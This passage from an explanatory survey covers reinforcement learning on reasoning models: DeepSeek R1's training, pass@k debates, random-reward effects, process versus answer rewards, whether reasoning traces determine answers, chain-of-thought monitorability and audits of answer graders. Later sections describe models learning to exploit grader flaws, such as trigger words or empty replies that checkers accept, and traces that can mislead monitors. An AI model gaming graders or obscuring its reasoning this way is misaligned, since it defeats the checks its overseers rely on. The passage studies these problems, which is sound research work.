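R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek sampled many of them, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had another model and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style. It then trained the base model on a few thousand of these examples and used the result as the starting point for R1.

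After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled new responses and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This is essentially STaR's filter without the hints, plus a filter for style. The filtering left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation. The combined examples average roughly 5,400 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

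The extra stages improved general usefulness much more than mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, less than two points above R1-Zero. On ArenaHard, where another model judges responses to users' requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. Some of R1's rewards also depended on the trace, such as one for keeping to a single language, so R1-Zero is the cleaner test of answer-only training.

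DeepSeek then trained six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the 800,000 examples. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. The one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, and the one trained on R1's saved traces reached 72.6%. Training on traces takes little compute, but only because DeepSeek had already trained a much larger model to find the solutions. The smaller model could also learn methods from the traces that it might never have found by itself.

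### Many attempts at the same problem

A higher score could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the chance of success on each attempt is as follows:

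| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better when each model gets one attempt. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves problem A and has an 87% chance of solving problem B, which the trained model never solves.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

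pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of eight responses are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when given few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts.

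They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training. These are its scores on competition-level problems held back from training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points.

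If the model rarely solves a problem, most groups of eight attempts at it contain no correct answer and so produce no update. The theory suggests that updates from other problems can meanwhile remove the rare approach that would have worked.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. A version that a different group had trained with GRPO solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a model trained on coding tasks solved 20, 19 of which its starting model had also solved. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, though they tested this on only two problems.

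They conclude that, in general, current training of this kind doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. On the same held-back problems, though, three of the six training algorithms they compared slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, by up to 0.6 points. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, all six did. These differences are small and the base model was already at 96% on MATH-500, so they don't show that training added much, but they suggest that a loss of coverage isn't inevitable.

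With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. This fits DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, because a student model can learn from a teacher's text without first solving the problems itself.

### Replies to the base-model result

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, because a base model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the answer. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

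Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing. They read the traces for some of the hardest problems that the base model solved, and nearly always found at least one with valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain their programming results, because the code has to pass a whole set of tests. So guessing probably inflates the base models' coverage in mathematics, but it doesn't account for the overall pattern.

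The stage at which reinforcement learning begins may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started from a model that was still partway through its initial training on text. After fine-tuning on example solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32. Without the fine-tuning, it raised both. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their mathematics experiments and still saw base models overtake the models trained with reinforcement learning at higher k.

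Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that models might discover more in longer tasks where they act and get feedback from their surroundings. *KARL* (2026) reports such a case, after training GLM 4.5 Air, an open Chinese model, as an agent for finding information. After three rounds of training, the model's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of 16. The trained model also solved training problems that the original had failed in all 16 attempts.

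The researchers call this direct evidence of expanded capabilities, but 16 attempts are too few to settle the question. A model that solves a problem 3% of the time has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models often needed far more attempts to catch up.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) made many of the early results harder to interpret by showing that rewarding a model at random, whether or not its answers were correct, could also raise its accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed graders, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

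Random rewards should not raise accuracy under the simple theory, because they increase and decrease the probability of each response by equal amounts on average. So either another part of the training procedure caused the gain, or the test was misleading.

One possible explanation is clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from changing a token's probability too much. Suppose it limits the change to a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The upper limit never affects a token with a probability of 0.9, which can rise by a factor of at most 1.11 before reaching 1, but the lower limit stops it from falling below 0.72. Random updates therefore no longer cancel out, and tokens that already have a high probability tend to gain. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in a code-like style, which helps with mathematics.

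Another possible explanation is memorisation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculation problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, but random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did not.

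*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treats every question the model gets right only after training as leaked, which could misclassify questions the model had learned to solve.

Some researchers doubt that clipping explains why random rewards raise accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers*, a review, also reports work that found the bias from clipping too small to teach the model anything, and found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

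Whichever explanation is right, a higher score for a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that correct rewards taught it anything. Good evidence would compare correct rewards with random ones, using recent problems and more than one family of models. DeepSeek didn't make this comparison for R1-Zero. However, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, where R1 did well, so the same effect probably explains little of DeepSeek's result.

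Memorisation may also contribute to base models' high pass@k scores, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama and on recent programming problems. A base model that has seen the solutions might recall one in a few of its 256 attempts, and its score would then overstate how many problems it can solve by reasoning.

### Separating new skill from better selection

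By late 2026, researchers were breaking the gains down in more detail. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that every score depends on the limit on response length. A base model may fail only because it runs out of tokens before it answers. If training teaches it to finish in time, its score goes up even though its ability to solve the problem hasn't changed.

The researchers therefore count a solved problem as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. They find such cases are rare, and most of the improvement comes from finishing more attempts and being more reliable. The rarity is more convincing because this test tends to overcount new knowledge, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would usually fail all eight attempts.

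*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another instance of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop may reflect a single problem, since the two scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervenes in a base model's responses to hard competition problems and attributes the gain from training to "a few decisions the base model would not make". This fits the theory's prediction that training mostly affects the tokens where a model could easily have chosen differently.

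*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined when new behaviour can appear, using a small artificial world in which a model had to learn to change its approach after its own failures. Whether training taught this depended on how many groups of responses were expected to contain a success with the new behaviour. Near the threshold number, the outcome depended on luck, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

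If a model tries a new approach successfully in one response out of 1,000, about 80 of 10,000 groups of eight responses will contain a success that training can reinforce. If the rate is one in a million, the expected number of such groups is 0.08, and training will probably never encounter a success. The researchers could estimate this rate before training began, but they tested only one kind of behaviour, and their fitted formula did not predict results for new model sizes.

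This helps reconcile the two sides. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus: training mainly improves selection on problems the base model already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

On long tasks, the distinction also matters less in practice. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time. It has learned no new steps, but it now regularly produces solutions that a thousand samples from the base model would almost certainly not include.

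## Training experiments: whether correct answers come with sound reasoning

Training on answers alone can make a model more accurate without making its written reasoning correct. Here is a possible trace for the divisor problem:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 157
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The first line gives the remainder as 157, but it is actually 147. To be consistent, the second line should divide by 157, but it divides by 147. The two errors cancel, so the trace reaches the correct answer, 21, and receives full reward.

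The trace also gives reason to doubt that the model uses what it writes. The 147 in the second line can't have come from the 157 in the first, so the model probably worked it out without writing down the steps. Researchers study the two problems separately, checking the steps to see whether the reasoning is correct and cutting or altering the trace to see whether the answer depends on it.

### Feedback on answers compared with feedback on steps

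*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model and the school word problems in GSM8K.

Answer feedback used STaR's filter without the hints. The model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Step feedback meant training the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. Human raters then checked every step in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model.

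At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers' simplest method for choosing one was to take the most common answer. They also trained reward models to score the solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, and a process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

| Training | How one of 96 solutions is picked | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
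|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, although answer feedback needs only one to four tokens of human input per problem and a written solution needs hundreds. The reasoning differed much more. In one case, which the researchers chose as an especially bad example, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day and doubled this to get the right answer, 12, but its reason for doubling was that "there are 2 days in a day".

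The rates of faulty reasoning are rough estimates. The 19.8% figure could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough.

The table also doesn't show that answer feedback made the reasoning worse, because Uesato and colleagues reported no rate of faulty reasoning for the model before training, and the model with better reasoning had been trained on human solutions. In a cleaner test, they applied the answer filter to the model already trained on human solutions. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within random variation.

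Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer. When they used this model's scores to choose which solutions to train on, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

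### Eighty times as many step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied the same question at OpenAI with a stronger model and the harder MATH problems. People labeled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with under 10,000 in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that the current reward model rated highly, because labeling these improved the model the most.

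Lightman and colleagues did not use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions. They kept that model fixed, had it write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and used a reward model to choose one. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, but if one drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18.

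The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems held back from training. It beat the outcome reward model however many solutions they had to choose from, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

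Uesato and colleagues found that step feedback barely improved final answers, which seems to conflict with Lightman and colleagues' results. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. They ran smaller experiments using their best process reward model instead of human labellers, so that they could vary the amount of data. A little step feedback did about as well as a lot of answer feedback, which matches Uesato and colleagues' result. With equal amounts of data, step feedback was clearly better.

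These smaller experiments also show that labeling flawed solutions as correct because their answers are right does some harm. An outcome reward model learned more from labels that rejected such solutions than from labels based only on checking the answer.

The two papers don't conflict on whether the reasoning is sound. Lightman and colleagues graded only final answers, so the 78.2% may include some solutions with faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues' ratings are more direct evidence of soundness.

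### What became of process rewards

A program can check a final answer at almost no cost, but a person has to read and understand each step of the reasoning. OpenAI collected nearly 1.1 million labels to get 800,000 usable ones, and accepted only labellers who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of the test questions. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because raters disagreed or problems were ambiguous.

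A common substitute for human labels is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count the right answers (*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). A 20-step solution with eight attempts per step requires 160 extra completions. *R-PRM* (2025) says the resulting labels are biased and noisy.

DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 but gave them up. R1 shows that a model can become very accurate without process rewards, but not that it would have done worse with them. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating R1's success as proof that process rewards are easier to exploit than answer rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also points out that DeepSeek's failed attempt came early in the project.

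Later researchers have mostly kept the answer as the main reward and given step scores a smaller role. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores to choose training responses, keeping correct answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores to rank wrong responses against each other, so that fluent but wrong reasoning gains no general advantage.

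*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the reward for right answers reached through faulty steps. A sound solution earns +1, a flawed solution with the right answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. Training reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so it starts to discourage flawed solutions as the model improves. In a group of eight with one sound, one flawed and six wrong responses, the average reward is −0.625, so training still reinforces the flawed one. With six sound, one flawed and one wrong, the average is +0.625, and training discourages it.

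This schedule reflects Ding and colleagues' finding that flawed solutions help the model learn to reach correct answers early in training but hold it back later. The penalty reduced the share of flawed solutions and raised accuracy on the AIME. It applies to false steps, which is different from penalising a model for revealing something in its trace, such as a plan to cheat.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

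Even a trace with no mistakes may have played no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by cutting the trace short. They keep only its first k tokens, force the model to answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. They then compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

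causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. If the model would answer 21 with 95% probability before writing any working, and the working never changes that, the score is 0. The score is high if 21 remains unlikely until the last division.

A trace with a low score may still be correct. A model that can find 21 without written working might also write out a valid calculation, but a reader can't rely on that calculation to learn how the model reached its answer.

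Yu and colleagues' second measure is verifiability, which they call sufficiency of reasoning. They delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, which tries to work out the answer once with the original question and once without it. The trace passes if the two answers match, because a complete trace should make the question unnecessary.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with answer-only GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, causal importance fell on 19 of them and verifiability on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace made almost no difference. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the number puzzle futoshiki ended up with traces that read only "reasoning process here", placeholder text from its instructions.

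This is probably because the models could learn many of these puzzles without written reasoning. To check, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the two kinds of training differed in accuracy by only about 5 points on average. Where at least one measure was higher, models that reasoned first did 18 points better.

Causal importance and verifiability rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The pattern was similar on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and verifiability from 0.23 to 0.42.

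Yet the trained model's sample solution from MATH reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square standing on one corner, with two diagonals of length 3, so its area is ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle, two of whose corners lie outside the region. Its base of 6 is double the square's diagonal and its height of 1.5 is half the diagonal, so its area is also 4.5. Yu and colleagues' two measures would not necessarily detect this error, because a false trace can still determine the answer and be easy to follow.

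### A few worked examples before reinforcement learning

Tasks that started with more useful traces tended to end with them too. The correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for verifiability. Yu and colleagues therefore tried improving the starting point on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They trained the model on a few traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the answers, and then ran the same answer-only reinforcement learning. The final scores were approximately:

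| Example traces | Causal importance | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Once the model had started to produce clear reasoning, answer-only reinforcement learning kept raising both measures. Two examples are too few to teach a new skill, which suggests that the model could already write useful traces but the answer-only reward did not favor them.

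Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, with little change in accuracy. But the steps could still be false. For example, one trace from a model trained this way includes the claim that 2 in hexadecimal is 8 in decimal.

These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and traces of at most 1,024 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, verifiability generally improved. The results are good evidence that answer-only rewards don't guarantee useful traces, but much weaker evidence about how often large reasoning models produce useless ones.

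### The "free gift" and its limits

Other researchers had noticed reasoning traces becoming more informative early in answer-only training, even though the reward didn't depend on their content. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) investigated when this happens by training Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, rewarding only correct answers and the right format.

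Their main test adds a hint to a question and asks a monitor to judge from the trace whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72. Averaged over both models, the score changed as follows:

| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
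|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following tasks ask for a response that meets stated conditions, such as a word limit. After Qwen3-4B had trained on the other task types, another 600 steps on instruction-following tasks raised its peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. Training it on science alone slightly lowered its science score and clearly lowered its code score. The early gains in the table are somewhat overstated, because they use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps and so benefit from random variation.

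The smaller model's average score was also higher after training on easy mathematics problems (0.39) than after training on hard ones (0.21), and the gap was wider on mathematics questions (0.45 and 0.06). Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems for training to produce a consistent way of reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training raised accuracy slightly but lowered the score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, so higher accuracy did not reliably come with more informative traces.

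Xiong and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Higher scores on the hint test were associated with more attention to the question and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model could therefore do well on the test by mentioning whatever is in the prompt, even if its reasoning doesn't determine its answer. They warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

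As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the hint test for Qwen3-4B, but agreed less consistently for the smaller model.

These findings are more encouraging than Yu and colleagues' results on puzzles, and the starting models may explain much of the difference. Unlike Yu and colleagues' models, both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned from long worked traces before the experiment began. A small amount of such training was enough to make the traces of Yu and colleagues' models improve as well.

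### When checking answers selects for sound steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derive an exact condition for a simplified model that chooses one operation at each step. On average, training makes an operation more likely at a given step if this ratio is above 1:

P(answer accepted | operation chosen) / P(answer accepted | operation not chosen)

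Long problems often satisfy this condition easily. Suppose each wrong step leaves only a 20% chance of still reaching an accepted answer. A trace with three wrong steps passes 0.8% of the time, and correcting any one of them makes success at least five times as likely. Barzilai and colleagues prove that in such cases the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

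With only two possible answers, length can make things worse. Suppose the model must learn which of 20 values, each +1 or −1, to multiply together. Any wrong set of values still gives the right product half the time, and a correct choice about one value helps only if all the other choices are correct. For a model that starts by choosing at random, making the correct choice about one value instead of the wrong one multiplies the chance of success by only about 1 + 1/524,000.

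The outcome can also depend on the starting model. In another of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, each solution has two steps. A solution passes if both steps are correct and fails if only one is. If both are wrong, the errors cancel out on half the questions, and the solution passes on those. If the model gets each step right with probability p, a correct step leads to success with probability p and a wrong step with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore favors correct steps only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts below that learns to make both errors every time, and its accuracy levels off at 50%.

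Lucky guesses are rarer when a question has more possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of attempts and gets 90% of those right, but guesses blindly in the rest. On multiple-choice questions with four options, only 61% of its right answers come from sound reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, more than 99% do. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about pairs of magnets. The model picked the right option after stating that one pair attracted each other, although the picture showed two south poles face to face.

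Correct answers can come with flawed reasoning even when the answer space is large. Ding and colleagues used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and an AI judge found faulty steps in 20% to 40% of correct responses from three models. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers alone, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct solutions with flaws stayed near 30%.

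*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* reports more encouraging results. It proves that answer-only GRPO favours correct traces on average if they lead to right answers more often than incorrect traces do. In a training run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, nearly all answers to easier questions were right, while many traces still had flaws. By then, most groups of responses to those questions would have received identical rewards and so produced no update.

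The two experiments used different models and different AI judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. In both, the flaws that remained didn't stop the model from getting the right answer. Checking answers discourages bad reasoning most on long problems with many possible answers, where a wrong step usually ruins the result. It does little to discourage lucky multiple-choice guesses, errors in reasoning the model doesn't need, or slips such as writing 157 and then treating it as 147.

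## Audits of graders: exact answers compared with free-form outputs

Answer-only training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. To audit a grader, researchers collect responses, use a more reliable method to determine which are correct, and count the grader's errors. These errors are either false negatives (correct answers that the grader rejects) or false positives (wrong answers that it accepts).

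### How a program checks an exact answer

Suppose the stored answer to a problem is 1/2, and a model ends its response with "x = 0.50" in the box where its instructions say to put the final answer. A typical checker then takes three steps:

1. It finds the box and copies out "x = 0.50", ignoring the rest of the response.
2. It normalises the text by removing "x =", stray spaces and other formatting, which leaves 0.50.
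3. It tests whether 0.50 equals 1/2. A crude checker compares the characters and rejects the answer. A better one uses algebra software to subtract one value from the other and accepts the answer if the result is zero.

Grading an exact answer doesn't require the chain of thought. But if the model doesn't put its answer in the box, the grader can't extract it, and a right answer earns no reward. According to *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, differences in how programs extract answers can move a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

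For code, the grader runs the model's program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For example, a function that computes greatest common divisors should return 21 for 1071 and 462. The tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on others.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from explicit rules. The grader is a small program called the kernel, which checks every step of the proof in the model's output and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The model may have written pages of informal reasoning before the proof, but the kernel does not receive them.

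### Why free-form work needs a judge

Suppose a patient who takes blood thinners asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One good reply warns about bleeding and suggests a safer painkiller. Another first asks whether the headache came on suddenly or followed a fall. The two may not share a single sentence, while a dangerous reply could match the first except for one digit in the dose. If the first reply were the stored reference, a program that measured overlap with it would score the dangerous reply higher than the second good one.

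Developers therefore grade free-form outputs with a judge, usually another language model, whose scores can depend on how a text is worded. Some evidence of this exists even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased the trained model's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of the gain came from wording that the grader scored highly.

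Judges of free-form work are also harder to audit. Auditors can usually establish whether a judge graded a mathematics answer wrongly, but for an essay they measure how often the judge agrees with human readers, who also disagree with one another. Most of the error rates below therefore come from mathematics and code, and they probably understate the difficulty of grading essays or advice.

### How errors weaken the reward

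With rewards of 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 − FN on average, where FN is the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns FP, the false positive rate. The model learns from the difference:

gap = (1 − FN) − FP

The gap is the share of right answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a perfect grader has a gap of 1. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, the gap is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. If it rejects 15% of right answers and accepts 35% of wrong ones, the gap is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50.

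Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the consequence for training. If the two error rates are the same for every response, then

average observed reward = FP + gap × true reward

Subtracting the group's average reward cancels FP. If the gap is positive, the average update then points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader, but its size is multiplied by the gap, which makes it smaller. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size again. The model learns nothing if the gap is zero and learns to give wrong answers if it is negative.

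The gap looks the same on easy and hard problems, but the share of rewarded responses that are right depends on the difficulty. If the model gets a problem right in 5% of attempts, 83% of the responses rewarded by the first grader are right, compared with 11% for the second. The second grader is still more than twice as likely to reward a right answer as a wrong one, so training with it should eventually favour right answers, but it needs many more samples.

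Models can learn from surprisingly noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, so correct answers earned only 0.20 more than wrong ones on average. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The model learned nothing when the researchers inverted half the rewards, which makes them uninformative. Without this control, the 40% result would be suspect, because random rewards have raised Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 in other experiments.

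The formula does not reliably predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers inverted 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning at the resulting gap of 0.40. The type of error also matters. In a programming experiment with a gap of 0.3, a model trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

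A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward r with (r − FP)/gap. With the second grader, an accepted response then counts as 1.3 and a rejected one as −0.7. Right answers average 0.85 × 1.3 − 0.15 × 0.7 = 1 and wrong answers average 0.35 × 1.3 − 0.65 × 0.7 = 0, the same rewards an error-free grader would give.

GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction, because it turns 1.3 and −0.7 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation. They also offer a version that needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second checker. In their experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters, both versions performed nearly as well as training with clean rewards. However, neither adds information,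 and when the gap is small, the correction magnifies the noise along with the signal.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that the grader's mistakes don't depend on the response's content. Many real mistakes do depend on it, and these can do far more damage even when they are much rarer.

Suppose a judge's only mistake is accepting every empty reply. If a model leaves the answer empty once in 1,000 attempts, the judge would do very well in an audit. But training would favour the empty reply, as it favoured the trick in the careful-reasoning example. If genuine attempts succeed 40% of the time and don't improve, empty replies make up 60% of all responses after eight rounds of filtering.

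Random false positives do not have this effect. If a grader accepts every wrong answer with the same 35% probability, all wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so training does not favor one over another.

*Checking the Checkers* summarises work in which Egashira and colleagues altered a rule-based checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word "python", the model's pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean rewards. When the trigger was instead the opening word "Certainly", pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. As the theory predicts, the damage depended on how much more often answers with the trigger passed than the model's other answers, and on how often the trigger appeared at the start of training.

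Some grader errors depend only on the question, so the model can't learn to trigger them. If the answer key wrongly gives 7 for the divisor problem, training rewards traces that end in 7, but only on that problem. The review finds that such errors slowly reduce accuracy or have a limited effect.

Most audits are less reassuring than they look because auditors usually test a grader on a fixed set of responses, while training keeps changing the responses until the grader scores them highly. One grader that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

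### Right answers that rule-based checkers reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) carried out the most careful audit of ordinary checkers covered here, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each problem. GPT-4o compared the 8,000 responses with the stored answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on a separate sample of 1,000.

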